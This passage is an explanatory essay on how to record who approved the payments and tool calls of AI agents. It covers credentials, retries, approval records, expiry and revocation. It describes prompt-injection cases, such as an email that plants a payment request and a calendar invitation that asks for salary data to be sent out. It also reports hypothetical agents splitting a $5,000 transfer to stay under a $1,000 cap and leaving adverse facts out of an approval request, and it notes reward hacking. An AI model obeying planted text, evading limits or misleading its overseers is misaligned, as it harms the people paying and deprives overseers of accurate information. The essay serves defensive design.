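# Recording who approved what AI agents do: retries, tool calls and calls between models

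## What AI agents do at system boundaries, and what approval means there

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software, which carries out the actions the model chooses. Unlike a chatbot, an agent with access to an email account can send a letter to a supplier as well as draft it. Agents also edit files, query databases, operate web browsers and make payments. One instruction from a person can set off a long series of actions, and the last may happen hours or days after that person agreed to anything. Someone who later investigates an action, such as an auditor or an unpaid supplier, has to find out who approved it, what the approval covered and whether it was still valid when the action took place. They can't learn any of this from a log entry that shows only that a program with a valid login made the request.

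### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools, keeps the history and resumes paused work. Anthropic's guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also counts guardrails and managing what the model reads as parts of the harness.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's software-development agent. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text the model has already read, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call. No person has to act between turns unless the developers have built in a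 pause.

A tool call is a model's request that makes an outside system read, change or send something. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use nearly this definition in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of how agents obtain permission to act. They count harmless reads as tool calls along with payments, on the ground that both need permission even though their consequences differ. In their account, "the model proposes", and the surrounding system still has to decide whether to allow the action.

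Most tool calls that matter cross a boundary, a point where a request passes between systems that different parties control. When a company's agent calls a bank's payment service, the company controls the harness and the bank controls the service. The bank receives a single message, without the conversation that led to the payment.

Two open standards give such messages a common form. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different makers find one another, hand over tasks and return results. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using MCP for tools and A2A for agents. A2A reached its first stable version only in March 2026, but more than 150 organisations now back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A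 joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

In an MCP exchange, a client inside the harness asks a server which tools it offers. The model picks one, the client sends the server the tool's name and its arguments (for a weather tool, the name of a city), and the server returns a result for the model to read. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the July 2026 specification that covers these calls, also requires each request to carry the protocol version and some details about the client software. Nothing required in the request identifies a person who approved the call. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but developers may design the interaction with the user however they like.

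The same version of MCP has no sessions, so a server cannot rely on state from earlier in a connection. This makes servers easier to run, but it also means that a server cannot use a previous message as evidence that somebody approved the current one. Evidence of permission has to arrive with the call, or the server has to look it up.

### How much agents use tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the fullest count of agent tools, finding 177,436 on 19,388 public MCP servers by February 2026, up from roughly 4,900 tools in January 2025. Surapani and colleagues rely on this count in their survey. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, also sorted the tools by what they do. Tools that change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026; the rest only read data or helped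 with analysis. Software work accounts for 67% of the tools. Servers that can make payments are a small share of the total, but their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads measure use only loosely, because an installation counts once whether the agent calls the tool a thousand times or never. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. A language model classified the tools by whether they read, reason or act, and human experts who checked samples agreed with it 81% of the time. The count excludes private tools, which presumably include many companies' payment systems, so Stein treats it as a lower bound on what agents can do. The study is good evidence that tools that let agents act have spread, but it does not show how many payments agents have made.

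### One invoice

Suppose Dana, a finance officer, gives an agent approval to pay one $500 invoice before 17:00 on Friday. The agent calls a second model to check the supplier's bank details, then calls the payment service. The payment call times out, and the agent retries it.

One small payment now involves Dana, the agent, the company that set it up, the second model and the payment service. Security engineers call each of them a principal, meaning a person, organisation or program whose authority a system can represent, limit and trace. Surapani and colleagues arrange similar principals in layers, with the human at the top as the source of legitimate authority.

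The harness attaches a credential to the payment call, a key or token that identifies the account or program making the call. The payment service checks that the credential is valid and pays. Dana approved this payment, but the credential doesn't show that. The harness would have attached the same valid credential to a payment of $5,000, or to one Dana had refused an hour earlier.

How much a credential reveals depends on its type. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a fixed key can use it, and the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from one that an attacker has taken over. Tokens under OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, are narrower because they list what the program may do. Yet a typical entry such as "email.send" leaves out the recipient, the task and the person behind it, just as a similar payment permission would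 leave out Dana, the invoice and Friday.

Better credentials exist than those in common use. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry the details of a single transaction, such as the amount and the payee. Surapani and colleagues think the token's format is the lesser problem. They think it is harder to connect a task that someone described in ordinary language, through a series of decisions by a model, to the one action at the end.

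### Authentication, authorization and approval

Much of the confusion about credentials comes from conflating authentication, authorization and approval. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization is permission for an action under stated conditions, and it can come from a standing rule or a person. Approval is an explicit decision by an identified person or a designated reviewer to permit a particular action or set of actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar distinction between authorization and approval. In that paper, an authorization gives the agent part of the user's authority, within the organisation's policy, while an approval confirms a sensitive operation or extends what the agent may do.

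Authentication, authorization and approval can each exist without the others. If company policy lets the agent pay any invoice under $50 without review, a $40 payment is authorized but not approved, because somebody wrote the rule but nobody decided on that payment. If Dana clicks "approve" on an invoice above her own signing limit, the payment has her approval but isn't authorized. The $5,000 payment with the valid credential passes authentication but has neither authorization nor approval. An auditor therefore can't infer approval from a successful login.

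Software often blurs the distinction as well. The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes MCP products that ask the user to click "yes" or "allow" before an action. The agency found that some implementations have no way to codify such approvals. In a product like that, Dana's click could release the payment without leaving a record to check. The guidance also warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a fresh approval, so an old approval may come to cover things the user didn't have in mind when giving it.

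The agency published this in May 2026, when authorization in MCP was optional and the protocol did not require any particular handling of expired or withdrawn tokens. The July revision brought authorization closer to ordinary OAuth practice, according to the project's own announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That should make it easier for a server to establish which program is calling and what it may do in general, but it does not establish whether Dana agreed to pay this invoice.

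### When the agent calls a second model

Dana agreed to a payment, but she may not have known that the agent would send a request to a second model. That request discloses a supplier's bank details to whoever runs the model, so the question of whether anyone permitted it arises before any money moves. The credential the agent uses for the request shows, at most, that the company has an account.

Zhou and Zhang discuss a comparable case in which an assistant prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. The assistant needs access to the source to read the records, permission to disclose them to any hosted service that processes them, and permission to share the draft with another agent for review. Delivery has its own conditions. Permission at one of these boundaries does not establish permission at the next. Likewise, Dana's approval of a payment does not by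 itself permit the agent to send the supplier's details elsewhere. A company rule might permit it, in which case the auditor needs to find the rule.

The trail becomes harder to follow if the second model makes its own tool calls. Suppose it looks up the account in a bank register, using a credential that belongs to its own operator. The request then correctly identifies the program but not Dana, even though every login along the way may be genuine. In the process Surapani and colleagues describe, the first agent summarises the task, the second receives only part of the description, and the final call uses a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

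The second model's reply may include a new account number for the supplier, and that information may well be correct. Zhou and Zhang separate information that may influence a decision from the authority to make one. A trusted directory can help an agent identify the right recipient, but no source gains the right to approve anything just because its text is in the agent's context. Whether the agent may pay the new account therefore depends on whether Dana approved a payment to the supplier or to a specific account number, and a record containing only "$500, approved" doesn't show which.

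### Two kinds of retry

The payment service has not replied in time. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have paid and its reply been lost; the two cases look the same from inside the harness. A retry is a further attempt at an operation that failed or whose outcome is unknown, and here it can turn one approval into two payments. The credential does not prevent this, because it is as valid on the second attempt as on the first. It may even still be valid at 17:05 on Friday, when Dana's approval has lapsed.

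Whether an approval covers a retry depends partly on who or what retries. Network code, the part of the harness that sends messages, can automatically repeat a request after a timeout, with the same payee and amount. If Dana's approval covered the content of the first attempt, it also covers the content of the second. But the approval may already have been used up, or may no longer be in force.

When a model retries, it writes a new request, which may differ from the old one. The MCP specification recommends that clients pass errors reported by a tool to the model so that it can correct itself and try again with adjusted arguments. Its example is a travel tool that rejects a departure date because it is in the past. Correcting a date is usually harmless, but a payment service might reject the supplier's account number, and the model might substitute one it found on an older invoice. The harness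 would then send a well-formed request with a valid credential, and the service would have no reason to reject it, even though Dana approved neither the number nor the substitution. A log that labels both attempts "retry" would not show that the account number changed, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

Both kinds of retry can occur for the same payment. Network code may repeat a call several times, then give up and report a timeout to the model, which may then issue a new request for the payment. The harness will then have made several attempts based on one decision by Dana, and some may differ from the others.

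According to the NSA's guidance, MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, the property that makes retries safe because repeating an operation changes nothing further. Whoever builds the client is responsible for this, and the agency warns that builders may handle it badly or overlook it. A service also cannot rely on MCP's message numbers to recognise a retry. For instance, when a server asks for more information before it completes a call, the client must give the renewed request a different number from the original. Unless the harness adds its own identifier that stays the same across attempts, the payment service can receive two requests for Dana's $500 with nothing to show that she approved only one.

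## Why accountability is recorded at the boundary: the theoretical case and its critics

The payment service can't tell two requests for Dana's $500 apart because it lacks the information that distinguishes them. The harness holds the history of attempts, the company holds its payment rules, and Dana knows what she agreed to. The boundary is the last place where code can check a specific request against all of this and still stop the request. This is the main argument for keeping accountability records there, and most of it predates language models.

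### Checking every request

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out design principles that security engineers still use. Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every protected object. Least privilege requires each program and user to work with only the authority the job needs.

Complete mediation rules out the common practice of checking a program only at login and trusting whatever it does next. This may be tolerable for payroll software that runs the same steps every month, but it is riskier for an agent, because the model chooses most of its actions after login. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to decide whether to allow each tool call, instead of relying on one broad credential issued at the start.

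Least privilege is harder to apply because agents are useful partly for choosing their own steps, which tempts developers to give them many tools and wide permissions in advance. Zhou and Zhang add that the minimum authority an agent needs depends on the plan it picks. An agent that checks the supplier's bank details in the company's own files needs less authority than one that sends them to a hosted model. Surapani and colleagues would apply the principle at several levels. For Dana's invoice, these include whether the agent has a payment tool at all, whether the current step needs it, and which payee and amount it may use.

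The 1975 paper also ties permission to accountability. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". If a company grants payment rights only to the agent's account, that account is the unit of accountability, and Dana does not appear. An approval step is what the glossary calls a prescript, a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which introduces human judgement.

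A component that checks every request can also record each one. It already has much of what the record needs, because the check depends on who is asking, what they are asking for, and which rule applies.

### The confused deputy

A permission check can succeed and still allow the wrong action. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code into a runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so engineers had given it a licence to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found the compiler's licence valid and let it overwrite the billing data.

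Hardy finds no one obviously to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone added the licence. Making the compiler check for sensitive file names wouldn't have worked for long, because someone would have had to update it for every new file. Hardy thinks the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

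An accurate log of the incident could have shown only that a licensed compiler wrote to a file in its own directory. To find the cause, an investigator would also have needed to know who ran the compiler and who supplied the file name.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. The equivalent for Dana would be a ticket that permits one payment of $500 to one account. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces the use of capabilities from end to end, and they warn that a ticket for "the email service" in general would still permit far too much.

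Agents recreate Hardy's problem with more parties. The person who asked, the model that chose the action, the harness that holds the credential and the service that acts are all separate. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the caller, but nothing in the call shows that the request came from a stranger's email.

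In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in material that a model will read. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorization, in which the attacker acts with the user's authority. On that view, better detection of suspicious text is useful, but it matters less than how much authority the attacker gains if the model obeys the planted text.

### Who passed authority, and where information came from

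To trace such cases, Surapani and colleagues sort principals into five layers, numbered from the person downwards.

| Layer | Principal | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user, or a person whose data is involved | Dana |
| 1 | Operator, the organisation that configures the agent | The company |
| 2 | Orchestrator, the main agent | The agent that pays the invoice |
| 3 | Sub-agents | The second model, which checks the bank details |
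| 4 | Tool endpoints | The payment service |

The layers describe the order of authority, not the route messages take, and real delegations can branch and merge. The operator has its own layer because its rules can conflict with the user's wishes. For example, Dana may ask for a payment that company policy forbids.

Surapani and colleagues then draw two graphs over these principals. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and that authority ideally narrows at each step. The provenance graph records where information came from and where it can go. This information includes user instructions, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool outputs. Tool endpoints appear in both graphs. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, and the inbox supplies text that anyone can write.

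If the model replaces the supplier's account number with one from an older invoice, the delegation graph looks the same as for the correct payment, running from Dana through the company and the agent to the payment service. Only the provenance graph differs, because it shows that the account number came from the older invoice instead of the one Dana approved. An auditor needs both graphs, and the request at the boundary combines the authority and the information they trace.

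A second example from the same survey shows how a check could use the two graphs. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and then email it. The checking code refuses both calls because the user delegated only calendar reading and the details of both calls derive from untrusted text, so it does not have to recognise the instruction as an attack. It then records the decision and the rule it applied, and the user can review the refusal.

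This constructed case assumes that the software can track which text influenced which call, which is difficult once a model has summarised or combined its sources. The outcome also depends on where the check is made. Code close to the model has access to the task and its history, but a sub-agent may call the email service by a route that bypasses this code. A check at the email service itself covers every call, but the service receives only a valid token and an outside address, so it must either refuse all external mail or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs checks in several places. Records are also needed in several places, because the payment service's log can establish that a request arrived, while the harness's log is more likely to connect it to Dana.

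That connection is often missing. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. If the sample was representative, most companies investigating a payment like Dana's might find only the name of a program.

### Why code outside the model should write the record

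Investigators could also ask the agent why it paid a different account, and its explanation may be right. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock accepts such reports as a supplement but not as authoritative evidence. Text that an attacker uses to steer an agent's behaviour can also steer its explanation. For example, an email that persuades an agent to pay a false account could also lead it to report that the supplier had changed banks.

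Caution is warranted even when nobody attacks the system, because training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Surapani and colleagues cite evidence that agents can learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. They therefore argue for placing checks outside the component that training optimises, and the argument applies equally well to the log. They grant that training models to resist planted instructions reduces the number of bad requests. But such training is not guaranteed to work, and it produces no evidence that anyone or anything decided to permit a particular call.

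In Silverlock's design, the parts of the system that enforce the rules write the log. These include the service that issues credentials, the engine that decides on each request, the harness and the network checkpoint. Entries go into an append-only store, which accepts new records but no changes to old ones. Any stronger protection against tampering must come from the storage system. Each entry identifies the task, the principal who started it, the program now acting, the operation and the result of the check, and distinguishes reading from creating, changing and deleting. The log doesn't have to contain every prompt or all of the model's reasoning, which limits how much private information it accumulates.

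Before the check, the harness freezes the complete request, including the recipient and the other arguments, and afterwards it executes exactly that version. Otherwise a log could hold a genuine permission for one request while the service received another, which matters especially for payments. DPoP, a common cryptographic standard for proving that the sender of a request holds the right key, doesn't prevent this mismatch. It covers the type of request and the address it goes to but not the body, where a payment request would normally carry the amount.

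Silverlock presents a reference architecture with a worked example. The architecture relies on the kind of network controls that Cloudflare sells, but the argument about self-reports does not depend on the product, because anyone who doubts an agent's conduct has the same reason to doubt its account of that conduct.

### Effects beyond the checked call

Complete mediation is difficult when one call sets off others. Zhou and Zhang note that a single agent action may affect tools, other agents and outside services. Dana's payment might also trigger a receipt to the supplier and an entry in the company's accounts, while the harness receives only confirmation that the payment succeeded. A sub-agent can also carry on after the main agent has changed its plan, and a stored copy of a document can outlast the permission to read the original. Zhou and Zhang conclude that checking only the initiating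 call cannot deal with these dependencies.

The usual reply is to add checks further along. Zhou and Zhang survey systems that intercept a browser's web requests or confine the program that runs a tool, which can cover routes that a check on the agent's tool calls may miss. Silverlock puts one check in the harness and another on outgoing network traffic, so a request that exploits a fault in the harness still has to pass the network's rules. But the network often can't read the content of encrypted traffic, and the company can't see the connections an outside tool server makes. Silverlock asks companies to make such gaps in the log explicit.

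More checks help less when another organisation controls the later boundaries. Surapani and colleagues rated three arrangements against seven requirements, including attribution, enforcement at the time of the call and tamper-resistant logs. A managed agent platform from a single cloud provider substantially covered four. An arrangement in which one organisation's agent delegates to another's covered none, mainly because the two sides share no identity system, rules or logs. The researchers assembled that last arrangement from protocol documents as an illustration, because their survey found no documented implementation to examine. The ratings still suggest that a boundary record is good evidence of what one party requested and why its system allowed the request, but much weaker evidence of everything that followed.

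### Permitted actions that add up

Companies can also check every call correctly and still get an outcome their rules were supposed to prevent. *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from the technology advisory firm Forrester, argues that most large companies control the systems around agents, through credentials, logs and approval steps, but leave the agent's reasoning ungoverned. It illustrates this with five tests.

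In one example, company policy caps each transaction at $1,000, and an agent asked to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000, each of which passes. In another, an agent with permission to look up customers one at a time retrieves 200 records and compiles a database that no employee could have exported. Five agents can also contact the same customer on one day while each keeps to its own limit of one message. Surapani and colleagues recognise the same weakness and compare it to an old problem with databases, in which a series of harmless queries can reveal a protected fact. None of the ten families of mechanisms they reviewed offers more than partial coverage of it.

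There is a fairly good reply for payments, because the checking code can keep a history. Forrester describes vendors whose software ties each process to a business item, such as an invoice number, and allows only one process per item. It then doesn't matter how many transfers the agent attempts or what it planned. The same rule would stop the second payment of Dana's invoice. Zhou and Zhang survey research systems that apply rules to whole sequences of calls or keep a running budget. One of these, Bounded Agents, assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, because two transfers that arrive together could otherwise both pass when the code compares each with the same remaining balance.

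Silverlock's design uses history differently, to restrict what an agent can do. When a task reads protected data, the system can remove the task's access to outside addresses, withholding the data until every checkpoint has applied the restriction. The agent cannot regain that access within the task. This limits leaks, but Silverlock doesn't claim it makes every remaining output safe.

All these methods require someone to state the limit in advance, in terms that code can count, and the monitor to observe every relevant call. Forrester's two remaining tests don't meet those conditions. In one, an agent asked for the cheapest suitable hosting provider starts to favour speed and recommends one that costs 40% more. In the other, an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier and mentions its low price, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company, but leaves out pending litigation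 and a failed quality audit. The manager approves. A log of that approval would be accurate but would badly mislead an auditor. To expose the problem, the log would have to include what the manager saw and what the agent had retrieved but left out.

Some vendors inspect an agent's plan before it runs, or stop a run that drifts from expected behaviour. Forrester considers the difficult cases unsolved for now, and warns that taking planning away from an agent removes much of the reason for buying it. The five tests are hypothetical, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* also states that oversight "must live outside the agent’s execution loop", so that companies can still intervene when an agent behaves unpredictably. So the objection is that records of single calls are not sufficient, which does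 not weaken the case for keeping them outside the agent.

### Whether tracing an action settles who is responsible

Responsibility may be unclear even when the records are complete and undisputed. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a cryptographic key signed something from proof that a person intended a particular result. Existing tools can prove the signature, but more cryptography can't prove the intent when a model has filled in the details. The problem is smaller when someone approves a specific payment, as Dana did, than when someone tells an agent to "deal with the invoices".

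Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that in some systems no satisfactory division of responsibility exists. They model people and AI agents as a network in which some members' outputs influence others. For each type of outcome, they divide responsibility into shares, and they require the division to meet four conditions:

- Attributability: a member can have a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
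- Foreseeability: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given its own action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches a set minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

They also make three assumptions. First, each AI agent acts partly as its human supervisor would want and partly on its own policy, which draws on private information. Second, members can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they have some effect on it. Third, when members influence one another in a loop, the effects die down and the loop settles into one stable state.

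The theorem concerns networks with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy among the agents in these loops, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop.

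Everyone in the loop has to predict the outcome through at least one agent that is partly unpredictable. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that nobody's foresight, and so nobody's share, can exceed 1 − *a*. The shares of the *n* members in the loop then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Members outside the loop can't take the remainder, because they had no effect on that type of outcome. Once *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold called the Accountability Horizon, the total falls below 1 and the division is incomplete.

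The threshold for a loop of three is about 0.67. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor works in a loop with a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender, and the lowest autonomy among the three is 0.175. A group of trading agents reaches 0.621, just under the threshold. If their autonomy rose to 0.70, the shares could add up to no more than 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. Better audit logs would not recover that tenth, because they don't change what anyone could foresee at the time. Tools that make an agent more predictable to its supervisor could recover it, but only by lowering the agent's autonomy.

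The theorem does not cover workflows that run in one direction, such as Dana's approval of a single invoice followed by a payment, however autonomous the agents are. A loop might form if the agent adapted its requests to her earlier rejections while she was still deciding. Even then, a check that blocks payments her approval doesn't cover would reduce how often the agent acts beyond what she would accept, which would lower its autonomy in the formula. Such enforcement affects the threshold calculation in a way that logging at the same boundary does not by itself.

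There is also reason to doubt the proof, because it infers how probable members can consider the outcome from how much information they have about one another's actions, and these are different things. With fully autonomous agents, the bound puts everyone's foresight at zero. But the paper defines foresight as the probability a member can assign to the outcome, and a member who knows nothing about the others can still assign 90% to an outcome that occurs nine times in ten. The claim that a satisfactory division always exists below the threshold also needs the further assumption that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran simulations on 3,000 randomly generated networks, but they present these as a test of the model's internal consistency, and they have not yet measured autonomy in deployed systems.

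The conditions are also open to dispute. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that courts can hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that cannot be divided, and they propose assigning responsibility to groups as one solution. The impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Another approach is to hold one named human overseer responsible, regardless of what that person caused or could foresee. A company could do this to Dana by making her answerable for everything the agent pays. A record of exactly what she approved would not prevent that, but it would give her evidence to contest it.

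## What an approval record says: approver, scope and expiry

If Dana has to contest a payment, a record that reads "$500, approved" won't help her much. An approval record is the stored statement of who approved what. It also gives the scope, meaning the actions, amounts and recipients that the approval covers, along with its expiry and its use limit. A full record for Dana's invoice might look like this, with invented values:

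| Field | Value in Dana's record | Dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Dana, finance officer, employee 4417; company login confirmed with a security key | Did Dana approve, or did someone else use her account? |
| Action and arguments | Pay invoice INV-2087 through the payment service; hash of the full request: 7c1e… | Did the service receive the request that Dana approved? |
| Payee and amount | Harbor Paper, account ending 4821; exactly $500.00 | Did the money go to the right account, in the right amount? |
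| Agent | The accounts-payable agent, identified by its own key | Did another program use the approval? |
| Start and end | Wednesday 2 December 2026, 10:14, to Friday 4 December, 17:00, New York time | Was the approval in force? |
| Use limit | One completed payment | Did the approval cover a second payment? |
| Conditions | Invoice still unpaid and undisputed; supplier's account unchanged | Did a later event end the approval? |
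| Policy version | Payments policy 12, which lets finance officers approve up to $1,000 | Was Dana entitled to approve? |
| What Dana saw | Stored copies of the approval screen and the invoice, with a hash of each | Did the screen mislead her? |

The record includes how Dana proved her identity because a colleague could have used her unlocked laptop. A security key, a small device she has to touch, makes that less likely, but it can't show that she read the invoice.

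A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing one digit of the account number gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different request with the same hash. The harness computes the hash when Dana approves, and the checking code computes it again just before the request goes out. If the hashes differ, the request has changed, provided both programs write it out in exactly the same way. An extra space or a different order of fields also changes the hash.

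Trivial changes also alter the hash. If the model corrects a spelling mistake in the payment reference, the codes no longer match and Dana has to approve the payment again. A company can avoid this by hashing only the fields that matter, such as the invoice number, account, currency and amount. It also has to store those values in readable form, because nobody can read them from the hash. If outsiders will see the hash, the company should add random characters to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who roughly knows the payment could try likely amounts and accounts until the hash matched.

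In a post for the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), Angie Jones gives an example of why the record needs an account number. A customer with account number 123 wants to change their delivery address, but someone has mistyped the number in a support ticket, so the agent changes the address on account 132 instead. The customer database reports success because it has no record of which account the customer meant.

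The deadline needs to be more precise than Dana probably made it. "Before 17:00 on Friday" could refer to when the agent sends the request, when the payment service accepts it, or when the supplier receives the money. Here, it means when the payment service accepts the request. The parties also need to know which clock determines the time. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes storing signed approvals in an append-only log and taking the time from that log instead of the user's device.

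The use limit counts completed payments. If it counted attempts, the first timeout would use up the approval before anyone was paid. Enforcing the limit is harder than recording it because the harness often can't tell whether an attempt succeeded.

The policy version matters if the rules change. If the company lowers Dana's signing limit to $400 on Thursday, the record still shows that she was within her limit on Wednesday. The company should state in the conditions field whether the new limit also cancels approvals she has already given.

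The stored screen protects Dana if the agent's summary of the invoice was wrong. The company has to keep the copy as well as its hash, because a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recreate a lost one.

### Three kinds of expiry

An approval can expire at a set time, after a number of uses, or when a condition changes. A time limit is the easiest to enforce, since the payment service needs only the record and a reliable clock, but it doesn't stop two payments on Thursday. A short limit may force the agent to ask again, while a long one leaves time for the invoice or the supplier's details to change. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's open standard for purchases by agents, recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task.

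An approval needs its own deadline, even if the agent's access token expires. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives an example of a payment token that lasts an hour and comes with a second token for renewing it. An agent with such a token could keep renewing its access past Dana's deadline of Friday at 17:00 unless the server that issues the tokens also enforces that deadline.

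A use limit prevents the second payment on Thursday, but only if every service that accepts the approval checks the same count. Two services with separate copies of the record could each accept the approval once. Without a deadline, an unused approval also stays open, so an agent that failed to pay the invoice this week could still pay it in March.

An approval that expires when a condition changes comes closest to what people usually mean when they approve something. Dana wouldn't want the payment to go ahead if the supplier withdrew the invoice on Thursday. But someone has to think of the condition in advance, and the software has to be able to detect it. If the supplier withdraws the invoice by phone, the approval will still look valid until somebody enters the withdrawal into the software.

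Some conditions are easy to check. Nelson's receipt contains a hash of the company's instructions to the agent, and can also contain hashes of the agent's tool descriptions and the model's state. If a hash no longer matches, the action doesn't go ahead. This works well for detecting changes to the text itself. However, Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may begin to forward data to an outside service while its name and the arguments it accepts stay the same. If its description also stayed the same, the hash would still match.

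Dana's record uses all three kinds of expiry, and whichever takes effect first ends the approval.

### Revocation

Revocation means withdrawing an approval before it expires. The record can state an expiry in advance, but a revocation comes later and has to reach the component that checks the payment. Nelson's draft allows some checks to run offline, without looking for revocations, unless the receipt carries a flag that forbids this. The flag is off by default. Turning it on would be sensible for payments, even though they would then stop whenever the revocation service was unavailable.

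How much revocation can achieve depends on how far the action has gone. Suppose Dana learns on Thursday that the company has already paid the invoice by cheque. If the agent hasn't sent the payment request, blocking the request is enough. If it has, revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel the request, as Zhou and Zhang note, so the company needs the payment service to cooperate. Once the payment has gone through, the company needs a refund. If the agent has sent the supplier's bank details to a second model, revocation can't recall them.

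If a request has timed out, revoking its approval blocks a retry but doesn't establish whether the original payment went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend asking the service and, until it answers, keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the approval under which the agent sent it. The company should therefore log the revocation as a new entry with its own timestamp and leave the original approval entry unchanged. Otherwise, an auditor might conclude that Dana never approved a payment that was valid when the agent sent it.

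### Approving one action or a class of actions

Dana approved one payment, but people often approve a class of actions. *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. That person has approved a budget, but not each choice the agent makes within it.

A broader approval means fewer interruptions but more risk. Suppose Dana handles 20 invoices a week, none above $500. If she approves each one separately, the agent interrupts her 20 times, but it can't pay anything she hasn't seen. She could instead approve all invoices of up to $500 from 12 named suppliers, totaling no more than $10,000 by Friday. The agent then interrupts her once, but if something misleads it, it could wrongly pay those suppliers up to $10,000. Without the $10,000 limit, it could make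 any number of $500 payments to them before the deadline.

A user can't always approve an exact action in advance. In AP2's example, a user wants to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The purchase doesn't exist yet, so the user can only approve conditions for it. A merchant that finds the request too vague can require the user to come back and confirm. According to PYMNTS, the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard, also halts riskier choices until a person approves them, and it records the terms an agent accepted before a purchase.

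Companies can also cut interruptions without widening the approval. Zhou and Zhang note that several tool calls may carry out a single decision. To pay Dana's invoice, the agent might look up the invoice, reserve the funds and send the money. It needn't ask three times if her approval clearly covers all three steps. The agent should ask again only when the next step is outside the approval, or when it isn't clear whether the approval covers it.

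People may not know in advance which actions an agent will need. Nelson proposes a rehearsal in which the agent attempts the task without access to anything real, while the software records every resource it tries to use. The user then reads a plain-language summary and signs the parts they accept. This should produce a more realistic scope than guessing. But a rehearsal may not include the timeout or changed account number that causes trouble in the real run, and the user depends on the summary being accurate.

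### How an approval loses its limits

A precise approval can become a broad permission by the time it reaches the service that acts on it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records the recipient and content correctly, but then issues the mail service a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service would accept that credential as valid and deliver the summary to Bob, or a different document to Alice. The credential no longer contains the limits, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help. Either the mail service has to receive the limits separately, or another component has to check the request against them before it reaches the mail service.

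Zhou and Zhang state the condition for avoiding this. Every effect that the controls allow must be one that the approved policy also allows:

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

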